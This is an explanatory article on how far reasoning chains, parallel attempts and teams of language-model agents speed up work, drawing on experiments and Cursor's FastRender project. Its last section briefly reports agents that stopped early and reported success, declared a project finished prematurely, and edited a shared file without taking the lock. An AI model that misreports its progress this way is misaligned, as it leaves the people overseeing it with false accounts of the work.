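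The practical importance of these limits is less certain than the proofs may suggest. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) applied one of the strongest proofs to real models and found that it guarantees failure only for prompts whose token count has more than 10³⁴ digits. The same study did find that written steps helped three models on two sets of maths problems, as expected. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) points out that a deeper model may also solve problems that a shallower one can't.

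It is also hard to tell how much of a chain is necessary. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) separates the tokens a task requires from those a model uses for summarising, backtracking and rederiving results, which a different design could reduce. For most specific problems, nobody can prove a useful minimum number of tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) explains that such a proof would usually need a lower bound on the problem's computing time, and that hardly any such bounds exist. A chain of 10,000 tokens therefore doesn't prove that the task has a critical path of 10,000 steps.

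### One long chain or many short ones

Several instances can each write a short chain of reasoning and then vote on the answer. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a single long chain on puzzles about networks of points. The simplest puzzle has two separate paths with shuffled labels, and the task is to find which of two end points is on the same path as the start. In a simplified model where each step reveals one point's neighbours, the paper proves that a chain covering less than about half a path's length is right exactly half the time, so adding more voters with chains that short doesn't help.

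A harder puzzle has a series of junctions, each with a short route, a long route and a dead end. The group trained one small model to write only the shortest path. It couldn't tell the routes apart in advance, so it had to guess at each junction. For a puzzle of depth five, the chance of guessing right throughout is 1 in 768, and each further level divides that chance by four. At those odds, the model would need about 3,500 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. Another model, trained to write out a full search with its wrong turns, solved every puzzle of this depth with one longer chain.

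Three much larger models, with about 32 billion parameters each, showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, and voting among shorter chains hardly helped. But Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that once chains were long enough, running more attempts in parallel became the more efficient way to improve. Liu and colleagues cite earlier tests on four sets of maths problems, in which longer chains beat voting among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens.

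However, longer chains aren't always better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several chains that a model had written for the same question. The shortest was right more often than the longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), accuracy on several problems rose with the length of the chain, reached a peak and then fell. The model determined the lengths in these comparisons, so some chains may have been long because the model made a mistake and kept writing. The results are compatible with a minimum length for each problem, but they give no reason to expect gains far beyond it.

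In a more recent test, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed a single attempt up to 131,072 tokens, so the chains were probably long enough. With one attempt each, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 maths problems. It solved 48 when it criticised and revised its answer, and 52 when it made three parallel attempts and then chose between them. The researchers ran each version once, so the four-problem gap between revision and parallel attempts is weak evidence for parallel attempts, but the results don't support the view that more serial work is always better.

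### What voting leaves out

The path puzzle is less serial than these experiments might suggest. Workers who share their results could join neighbouring pieces of a path into longer ones. If the pieces double in length each round, ten rounds cover a path of about 1,000 steps. Separate chains can't do this because they can't use each other's results. So the experiments show that voting is a poor substitute for a long chain, but they don't show the same for cooperation.

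*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) analyses this difference for teams of language models. One of its tasks is to find whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each agent can process part of the string, and the agents then combine their results in pairs. With 1,024 digits and 32 agents, this takes about 32 + 5 = 37 steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with 1,024 for one agent. If agents with equally short chains of reasoning instead each read the whole string and vote, the number of agents needed grows exponentially with a power of the string's length.

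In tests with Llama models, combining results in pairs was more accurate than voting, especially on long strings. The models also repeated the question and explained the procedure at every step, so communication took longer than the theory predicts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that agents can shorten the critical path substantially only by communicating more as the problem grows. Contention and coherency costs therefore apply most where cooperation saves the most time.

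### Many independent attempts

Independent attempts have neither cost while they run. If each attempt has a chance q of success, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and 90% with 230. Running them all at once takes little longer than running one.

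Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt result by any model at the time was 43%.

A gain like this requires that someone can recognise a correct answer and that the copies do not all fail for the same reason.

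### Checking the answers

Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If only 1% of attempts are correct, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Iyengar (2026) derived a formula for this situation in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. With 100 attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is 44%, compared with 63% if the check accepted no wrong answers. With 1,000 attempts the chance is about 50%, and further attempts can't raise it because only about half of the accepted answers are correct.

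Measured checks can be much worse than this. For a set of competition maths problems, Iyengar used published answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. With enough attempts, at least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%. Adding judges may not help much either, because in another set of problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the best number of attempts at programming tasks is often below ten if wrong answers are also penalised.

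Programs are easier to check because people can run them. In the test by Yang and colleagues, five models each wrote three programs for 100 tasks. Choosing the program that passed the most of the task's published examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. When the same models judged the programs instead, only 376 were correct. In 61 cases, though, the judging step failed to choose a program, and keeping the first available one would have been enough, so most of the difference came from these failures rather than from bad choices.

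Some tasks don't allow repeated attempts. An agent that has sent an email or changed a customer's account can't discard that attempt and start again. For such tasks, the researchers had the models write several plans and choose one to carry out.

### Errors that copies share

In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts succeeded 27% of the time, averaged across problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Using each problem's measured success rate instead, the expected share is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model, Gemma-7B, tended to fail on the same ones. Once the easier problems are solved, each additional success often takes exponentially more computation, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

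Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured shared errors directly. They gave 15 models 529 questions that call for rough estimates, like the classic one about the number of piano tuners in Chicago. If each copy erred at random around the right answer, averaging would cancel most of the error. But across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation, ρ, of 0.906. The number of independent answers that N copies are worth is

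N / (1 + ρ(N − 1))

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with ρ in place of the serial fraction. Thirty copies are worth 1.1 independent answers, and no number of copies can be worth more than about 1.1. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging thirty answers without a shared error would have reduced it by 74 to 79%.

Three rounds of discussion among the copies removed 93% of the spread between their answers but left their shared error unchanged. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model, but no mixture was better than the best model in it.

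The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the most capable systems. Averaging is also a hard test for copies, because one excellent estimate among thirty barely changes the result. If a reliable check can pick out a correct answer, one success is enough, and the result depends on how often all the copies fail together.

### Ten copies or one faster instance

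Suppose a company can either run ten copies of a model or make one instance ten times as fast. For a job with p = 0.9, such as the survey, ten copies give a speedup of 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3, and finish in 19 hours. The faster instance finishes in 10 hours because it also does the planning and merging ten times as fast. An instance 5.3 times as fast would match the ten copies, and it wouldn't have to brief other instances or wait for them.

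If there are ten separate surveys to do, both choices finish the last one after 100 hours, so their throughput is the same. But the copies deliver all ten surveys at the end, while the faster instance delivers one every 10 hours. Its clients wait 55 hours on average instead of 100.

A company often doesn't have this choice. It can buy more chips to run more copies, but those chips can't write the later tokens of a single chain before the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues therefore call for hardware that does each step faster, such as very large chips with fast on-chip memory. Only the critical path needs such speed. If a lead instance ten times as fast does the planning and merging in 1 hour, and ten ordinary instances split the reading and finish it in 9 hours, the survey also takes 10 hours.

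A faster instance doesn't shorten waits for anything outside the computer. If 5 of the 10 serial hours are spent waiting for the client's answers, the survey takes 14.5 hours with the faster instance and 19 with the ten copies.

### Kinds of cognitive work

Searching a large collection for one fact requires very little sequential work. Each instance can search its own documents, and only the one that finds the fact has to report it. In the analysis by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, neither the critical path nor the communication grows with the size of the collection. More of the work must be done in order when each fact is needed to look up the next. For example, an instance has to know who George's friend is before it can look up the friend's boss. When different agents hold the facts, the critical path grows with the number of lookups, and adding agents doesn't shorten it. This result assumes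 that agents receive one short message at a time, so they can't exchange whole tables of partial results.

Checking a proof is much easier to divide than finding one. Each line depends on earlier lines, but a checker can take those as given, so 1,000 workers could check 1,000 lines at the same time. Instances can search for a proof by trying different strategies in parallel. This requires a reliable way to recognize a correct proof, which a program that checks formal proofs provides. Within one strategy, some instances can assume an intermediate result while others try to prove it. If the result turns out to be false, the work that relied on it may be lost.

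Debugging usually alternates between running tests and deciding what to test next. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) gives iterative bug fixing as an example of work with a sequential bias. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes broke a program. A single instance can find it in ten tests by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding half of the remaining changes. With 31 instances testing different versions at once, each round divides the remaining changes into 32 groups, so the search takes two rounds. It is five times as fast, but it uses 62 tests instead of ten. If one fault hides another, nobody can look for the second until someone has repaired the first.

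Planning is more serial when each action changes what is possible afterwards. Instances can examine different first actions in parallel, but each has to work through the consequences of its own in order. Liu and colleagues constructed decision problems in which even finding an approximately best choice of actions is inherently serial, under the usual unproved assumption. Other plans have parts that can be worked out in parallel. For example, a company can plan delivery routes for two distant cities separately, although the stops within each route affect one another.

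Experiments are hardest to run in parallel when each design depends on the previous result. Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting by running the follow-up experiments for every possible result at the same time as the first experiment. Five stages take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 experiments if each experiment has two possible results, and 11,111 if each has ten. The researchers also have to list the possible results beforehand, and an unexpected one may require an experiment nobody has prepared.

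## Controlled experiments with teams of language models

Experimenters can test these limits directly with teams of language models, because they can choose the job, the number of agents and how the agents communicate. Some experiments time a team on a fixed job, which gives the speedup in Amdahl's law. Others compare how many tasks a team and a single agent solve, often when both use the same total number of tokens. A team can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

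### Coding jobs with known dependencies

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on jobs whose parallel fraction, p, they had set. Each job consisted of twenty small programming tasks, each with a description and a test. Together the tasks produced a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data or a picture drawn by code. In the highly parallel version, eighteen tasks were independent (p = 0.9). In the mixed version, ten tasks formed a chain and the other ten were independent (p = 0.5). In the highly serial version, sixteen tasks depended on one another (p = 0.2).

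Teams had one to five agents, all running the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In the first experiment, the researchers decided in advance which agent would do which task. They ran each combination five times and measured the time from start to finish. Amdahl's law gives these speedups for the three versions:

| Agents | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
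| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Teams gained most on the highly parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the highly serial ones, as Amdahl's law predicts. On the highly parallel jobs, the typical speedup across team sizes was 2.19, significantly below what the law predicts. The shortfall came mainly from the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams. The Claude teams did not fall measurably short.

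A team that reaches Amdahl's figure may still have lost time, though, because the true limit for some of these jobs is higher. Amdahl's formula assumes that the other workers wait during the serial part. In a mixed job, one agent can work through the chain of ten tasks while another does the ten independent ones. If all the tasks take equally long, two agents finish in half the time of one, a speedup of 2 instead of 1.3. The critical path, which is half of the total work, sets the limit here.

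### When agents choose their own tasks

In the second experiment, the agents had to divide the tasks among themselves by sending messages. The median speedup was 0.88, so the typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. When the researchers assigned the tasks, the median was 1.36. These medians combine all the jobs and team sizes, so they can't be compared with the limit of 3.6, which applies only to five agents on highly parallel jobs.

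Much of the loss came from conflicts over shared files. Sometimes several agents edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's work. Agents also replaced files that a teammate had written in an earlier round, or started a task before anyone had finished the tasks it depended on. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. These counts include failures partway through a job, which the agents may have fixed later.

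Self-organised teams also sent more messages, and the number rose with team size. They had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens and sent messages but finished no task. In these rounds, two agents often wanted the same task or were still discussing what to do next.

Teams whose agents chose their own tasks lost less time to slow agents, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work. In a typical round, the slowest agent took 1.42 seconds longer than the average, compared with 2.64 seconds in teams with assigned tasks. With assigned tasks, the delay was longer on mixed jobs than on highly parallel ones, because a slow agent on the chain of dependent tasks holds up everything after it. The time saved by letting agents choose was too small to make up for the conflicts.

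On highly serial jobs, teams with assigned tasks used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, for a speedup of only 1.13. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size, but speedup showed no clear trend.

That lack of a trend doesn't fit the universal scalability law well. If two agents have a relative capacity of 0.88 and σ is 0.1, κ must be about 0.59, and five agents would then have a capacity of only 0.38. Much of the lost capacity seems to come from working as a team at all, rather than from each further agent. However, five agents are too few to show what happens in larger teams, and Mieczkowski and colleagues leave a test of the law to future work.

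The comparison also favours assigned tasks because it leaves out the time the researchers spent planning the assignments. They had written the jobs, so they knew every dependency. A lead agent would have to work out the dependencies first, which would add serial work, and it might get some wrong.

### One token budget for the whole team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, gave teams and single agents the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Each added agent therefore left less of the budget for the others, whereas in the scaling laws each added worker brings its own resources. The experiment can show whether dividing a fixed budget is worthwhile, but not whether a company with three times the budget should run three agents.

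The study began as a preprint covering 180 configurations. Each configuration combined a model, a way of organising agents and a *benchmark* (a standard set of test tasks). The journal article covers 260 configurations because the group added two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The revised preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiments in detail.

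The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that divided the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct communication between agents. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

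| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
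| PlanCraft | making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. The financial tasks divide naturally. One agent can read the news about a merger, another the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations, and each can start without the others' results. Centralised teams did best, with a success rate of 63.1%.

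Making an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent had a necessary job. The agents' messages to each other used tokens that a single agent could have spent on the task.

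Teams take more turns than a single agent, so a fixed token budget leaves fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. With about 4,800 tokens per attempt, the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team 110. Kim's group fitted a curve in which total turns grow with the number of agents to the power of about 1.7. It predicts 157 turns for ten agents, or 31 tokens per turn, but this prediction is rough because the fit uses averages from small teams.

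In a smaller test, the group ran teams of up to nine agents on two Gemini models. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little beyond five.

Teams of agents can do worse than a single agent even when given more time. *The Cost of Coordination* compared single ChatGPT-4o agents with teams of two on situation puzzles, in which a solver questions a host to find the explanation for a strange event. The teams were less accurate. About 47% of the loss came from asking the host fewer questions, because the agents were talking to each other instead. The rest seemed to come from difficulty in combining the answers into a solution. Doubling the time increased the number of questions but didn't change the ratio of the teams' results to the single agents'.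 If the loss had come only from a fixed amount of time spent at the start, such as on agreeing on a plan, more time should have reduced it.

### How well the single agent does alone

Kim's group also looked for a way to predict when a team would help. They found that adding agents is unlikely to improve the result if a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. A good single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

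On the two added benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). But each combination used only 20 tasks, so a typical success rate was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Chance can produce a similar pattern, because a single agent that was lucky on its 20 tasks is more likely to score above 45%, and a team running the same model will probably look worse in comparison.

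The statistical support is also weaker than the journal article's title suggests. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so they are not independent tests. After the researchers corrected for this, single-agent success remained a significant predictor, but its coefficient was positive, so models that do well alone also tend to do well in teams. The term for the threshold effect, single-agent success multiplied by the number of agents, had a negative coefficient, as expected, but the preprint describes it only as a directional pattern after the correction. Another effect, in which overhead did more harm on tasks with many tools, was significant on the original four benchmarks but not on all six.

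The threshold also leaves some results unexplained. On WorkBench, where the single agent solved 62.9% of the tasks, decentralised teams did about 6% better, although the other three kinds of team did worse. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent's success rate was about the same as on Finance Agent, but the best kind of team gained only 2%, compared with 81% on Finance Agent. The journal article calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right. Even if the threshold stays fixed, the tasks that benefit from a team could change as models improve, because a later model may do well enough alone on a task that today's agents need a team for.

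### A model trained to work in organisations

Most of the models in these experiments had probably had little training in working as a team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do so. The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and runs as a lead agent that can bring in up to eight specialists. All the agents have the same weights and differ only in context. They share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of the others' work.

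The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns rewards more likely. They gave every agent in an organisation the same reward, based on the group's total result, without estimating each agent's contribution. Each attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Parallel work raised the reward if it increased what the group achieved before the limit.

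Kimi K2.5 also directs teams of agents, but its developers trained only the orchestrator and kept the subordinate agents' weights fixed. Zarov and colleagues write that the developers did this because it was unclear which agent deserved credit for a result and because joint training could be unstable. *Avalon-M1* shows that joint training can work, but it doesn't compare the two methods on the same model.

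### How coordination grew with the team

Zarov and colleagues measured what share of their working time agents spent on coordination, such as sending messages or reading a teammate's record. On long tasks in the last quarter of training, it rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. The researchers compared this growth with two simple models. Let n be the number of agents, including the lead, and let c be the share of an agent's time that one communication channel takes. If every agent communicates with every other, each has n − 1 channels, and the share of time spent on coordination is

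u(n) = c(n − 1)

In a tree, where each agent except the lead reports to one other, there are only n − 1 channels in total. Each takes up time for the two agents at its ends, so the average share is

u(n) = 2c(n − 1)/n

Both formulas give c when n is 2, so c can be set to the 12% measured for two agents. The first formula then predicts 96% for nine agents, and the second, the tree, predicts 21%. The measured share was 30%, much closer to the tree. When the researchers fitted c to all the team sizes together, the tree matched well, and only the largest teams were slightly above it. On six long benchmarks that were not part of the training, the share was 28% with up to four specialists and 34% with up to eight, and the tree again fitted better.

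Larger teams benefit because, in a tree, the average share of time spent on coordination never exceeds 2c. Nine agents that each spend 30% of their time on coordination have the equivalent of 6.3 agents left for the work itself, compared with 1.76 for two agents at 12%. If coordination were the only loss, output would keep rising with each added agent.

There are reasons to doubt that this would continue with hundreds of agents. The tree formula gives an average, so an agent at the centre can still be overloaded. The teams were also not quite trees, because each specialist communicated with about one more colleague for every three agents that joined. That is a third of the growth rate in a team where everyone talks to everyone, but the number of colleagues still has no upper limit as the team grows. The measured share also counts duplicated work as productive time.

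Attempts with very little coordination and attempts with a lot of it both scored below average. The best share of coordination was 5 to 15% for small teams and 15 to 20% for large ones. The largest teams spent more, 30% on average, but this doesn't prove that they should have communicated less, since a team whose work is going badly may have more to discuss.

### Which team size scored best

The table gives Avalon-M1-Mini's scores for different limits on the number of specialists. The last two columns are for a single agent that had to keep working until it had used as many output tokens as the eight-specialist team, and for eight agents that worked separately before another instance chose among their answers.

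| Benchmark | No specialists | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| IMO-ProofBench (hard proofs) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
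| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| EdgeBench (research and engineering) | 18.5% | 19.2% | 19.9% | 18.1% | – | – |

Scores on professional work and research reports, which can be divided into sections, kept rising as teams grew, up to the largest team. In web research, two specialists produced all of the gain. On the other three benchmarks, eight specialists did worse than four, and on software faults they also did worse than no specialists.

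The EdgeBench result comes from 784 attempts at 49 open-ended problems, each lasting up to 12 hours. The score at any moment is the best result so far. A single agent improved fastest at first because the teams had to hire and plan before starting. Teams with two or four specialists overtook it after about 0.4 hours and stayed ahead, while the team with eight never gained a clear lead. The final differences are less than two percentage points, and the researchers advise caution about both their size and the crossover time.

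The training method may have made the largest teams look worse. The researchers penalised a lead agent during training if it hired fewer specialists than the limit allowed, to teach the model to work in a team. This penalty encouraged the lead to hire eight specialists even when four would have been enough. The results show what happens when a team is too large for its task, but a lead trained to choose the best team size might avoid some of the decline.

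A large part of the gain from teams came from using more tokens. On the benchmarks where the team of eight beat an ordinary single agent, the single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of the gain. On average over 14 benchmarks, the team scored less than one point higher than the eight separate agents. The separate agents did much better in web research, because one of the eight attempts often succeeded and the selector could recognise it.

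### Time at equal token budgets

The team's main advantage over the single agent with equal tokens was speed. It took about a third as long on average, for example 48 minutes for a hard proof instead of 132. It was also nearly twice as fast as the eight separate agents, whose final answer was ready only after the slowest attempt had finished and the selector had read all eight.

On most benchmarks, between 26% and 50% of the team's output tokens were on the critical path. With the work divided as it was, even an unlimited number of agents could have produced the team's total output at most two to four times as fast as one agent. The team of nine therefore came fairly close to its limit, and more agents would have helped only if they had also shortened the critical path.

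This threefold advantage is not a speedup in the sense of Amdahl's law, because the single agent normally stops much earlier. Compared with a single agent left to stop on its own, the team gave a better answer in many cases but took longer. It usually produced four to eight times as many output tokens and took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long. On a set of short health questions, which took less than three minutes, the team took three times as long because most of the time went to hiring and coordination.

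Zarov and colleagues also calculated the times rather than measuring them. They assumed that every agent reads 15,000 tokens a second and writes 50, then added the time its tools took. This makes the comparison fair, because it removes delays caused by other users of the same computers. But it leaves out any contention among the agents for those computers, which a real team might face.

### Code output on open-ended and fixed tasks

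Gustafson's law suggests that larger teams should be more useful on tasks that can grow. Zarov and colleagues tested something similar by counting the lines of code that teams of different sizes wrote. They divided the training tasks into open-ended ones, where many strategies can work, and procedural ones, with a single answer or a fixed specification. Code output grew as the number of specialists raised to the power of 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on procedural ones. At these rates, eight specialists write 3.9 times as much code as one specialist on open-ended tasks and 1.9 times as much on procedural ones.

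The exponents probably understate the growth, because the researchers counted only the specialists and left out the lead agent, which also writes code. If every agent, including the lead, wrote the same amount, going from one specialist to eight would raise the number of agents from two to nine. Output would then grow 4.5 times while the number of specialists grew eight times, which gives an exponent of about 0.73. The exponent of 0.66 for open-ended tasks is close to that. The researchers say they would need to repeat the calculation with the lead included to confirm both exponents and the difference between them.

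Lines of code are also a poor measure of finished work. A team that writes the same function twice produces more lines without getting further, and a good programmer may improve a program by deleting code. On a procedural task, extra agents might write tests or review the program, which can improve the result while adding few lines. The teams also had only one to eight specialists, a narrow range for estimating an exponent.

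### The reported peak at 16 agents

A company report, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* (Shaw), states that performance in an NTT Research experiment peaked at 16 agents and then declined. It recommends that companies find the limit for their own systems. The experiment, described in *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), tests a kind of teamwork quite different from dividing a job.

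Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag, and the group has to work out which country the flag belongs to. In the version with the peak, all the agents ran GPT-4o, an older model, and talked in pairs. One agent told another which country it thought the flag belonged to, and the listener kept up to eight of the most recent messages it had received. The groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents.

As the groups grew, they agreed on a wrong country less often, but more groups split between the right country and a similar one. In one example, four agents had too little evidence to identify the French flag, while sixteen agreed on France. A group of 64 had more pieces of the flag but also more support for the wrong answer, and it split between France and Peru, whose flags both have vertical red and white bands.

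The decline depends partly on how Pavlova and Tanaka measure accuracy. They use the average share of agents that end with the right answer. If the answer is France, and 40 of 64 agents choose it while 24 choose Peru, accuracy is 62.5%, although a majority vote would be correct. The length of a run also grows only in proportion to the number of agents, so the average agent has no more conversations in a large group than in a small one. Larger groups might do better if each agent had more conversations.

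How agents treat each other's reports also affects accuracy. In another version, all agents could see all the current guesses, and accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.81 when the researchers changed the instructions for using them. So there is little reason to expect a peak at 16 in other systems. Shaw acknowledges that the number is specific to the task, model and form of communication, and Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about working teams of agents from their game.

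### Ceilings, declines and the effect of training

Adding agents most clearly stops helping when the work can't be divided further. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments, extra agents with assigned tasks brought almost no benefit on highly serial jobs. Avalon-M1-Mini's web research stopped improving after two specialists, while results on JobBench and DRACO had not levelled off with eight.

The declines have several causes. Self-organised coding teams overwrote each other's files, the teams in PlanCraft spent a fixed token budget on messages, and the agents in the flag game failed to agree. Avalon-M1-Mini's scores on proofs and software faults also fell when the number of specialists rose from four to eight, but the cause can't be determined from the scores. Only the coding teams' conflicts are clearly a coherency cost.

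Training seems to make teams more useful. With up to eight specialists, Avalon-M1-Mini scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average than it did alone. Nemotron 3 Super, which another company trained from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower as a team when it used Avalon's software. Zarov and colleagues note that Nemotron may have been unfamiliar with the software, so the difference doesn't prove it is worse at cooperation in general. Their own company, General Reasoning, ran all the tests.

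There is less evidence that training moved the ceiling or the peak. On EdgeBench, the average score across all four team sizes, including the single agent, rose from 8.1% to 18.9% during training. After training, the best and worst team sizes differed by only 1.8 points, and four specialists still did better than eight. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore came from agents getting better at the work, whether alone or in a team.

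## Software projects built by many agents at once

Most of the controlled experiments used fewer than ten agents, on jobs that took minutes or hours. Engineers have also put dozens, hundreds or thousands of agents on single projects that lasted days or weeks. The main accounts come from the people who ran these projects. None of them measured how long one agent would have needed for the same job, so nobody can calculate a speedup. The accounts are still useful because they describe where the agents interfered with each other and what the engineers did about it.

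### Twenty agents and one locked file

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used agents to build an experimental web browser called FastRender. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind it, began with a single agent, which lost track of the job and often stopped and reported success. He then tried larger groups to find out whether ten times as much computing would produce ten times as much useful work.

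*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post by Lin, described the first attempt, in which all the agents had equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, then claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it for too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later post by Lin, put their output at that of one to three agents.

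If the whole loss was contention, κ is zero and the universal scalability law gives

σ = (20/C − 1) / 19

A relative capacity, C, of 2 gives a σ of 0.47, and a capacity of 3 gives 0.30. A capacity of 1, the low end of the later range, gives a σ of 1, so extra agents would add nothing. The formula assumes that all the agents reach the file at the same time. If they arrived at random, capacities of 2 and 3 would mean that each agent needed the file for half or a third of its working time, respectively. Writing down a task should take far less time than that, which fits Lin's report that agents kept the lock while they did other things.

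A single measurement can't show the cause, however. The table compares two explanations for a capacity of 2 with twenty agents.

| Assumed cause | Parameter | 7 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contention only | σ = 0.47 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Coherency cost only | κ = 0.024 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Reducing the group to seven agents would lower output slightly in the first case and raise it by three quarters in the second. The long waits suggest contention, but some of the loss may have had little to do with the size of the group. If an agent crashes while holding the lock, every other agent has to wait, however many there are.

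Lin's group then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency. This was simpler and more robust, and it dealt with the waiting, but it did not settle which agent should do what. The agents still made little progress. They avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

### Planners and isolated workers

The next versions gave agents different roles. In one, a planner wrote out the whole approach, a lead agent assigned the tasks, and a judge decided at the end whether to start another round. Every round had to wait for its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change partway through. In another, one lead agent did the planning, assigning, reviewing and merging. It had too much to do, and sometimes it stopped launching new agents, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early.

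The final design was a tree. A planner at the top divides the project and can hand parts of it to other planners, which can divide them further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code, and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a single report describing what it did, what it found, and any concerns.

Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Lin, that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, with roughly 300 on each machine. Most *commits*, the saved changes that agents add to the shared code, didn't conflict with others, which Lin attributed to how the system divided the tasks. The machines could support so many agents partly because an agent spends much of its time thinking rather than running programs.

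Cursor's engineers originally added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the workers' output. With hundreds of workers, it soon became a bottleneck, so the engineers removed it and let the workers resolve their own conflicts. This ended the queue but left no agent whose job was to check quality across the whole program.

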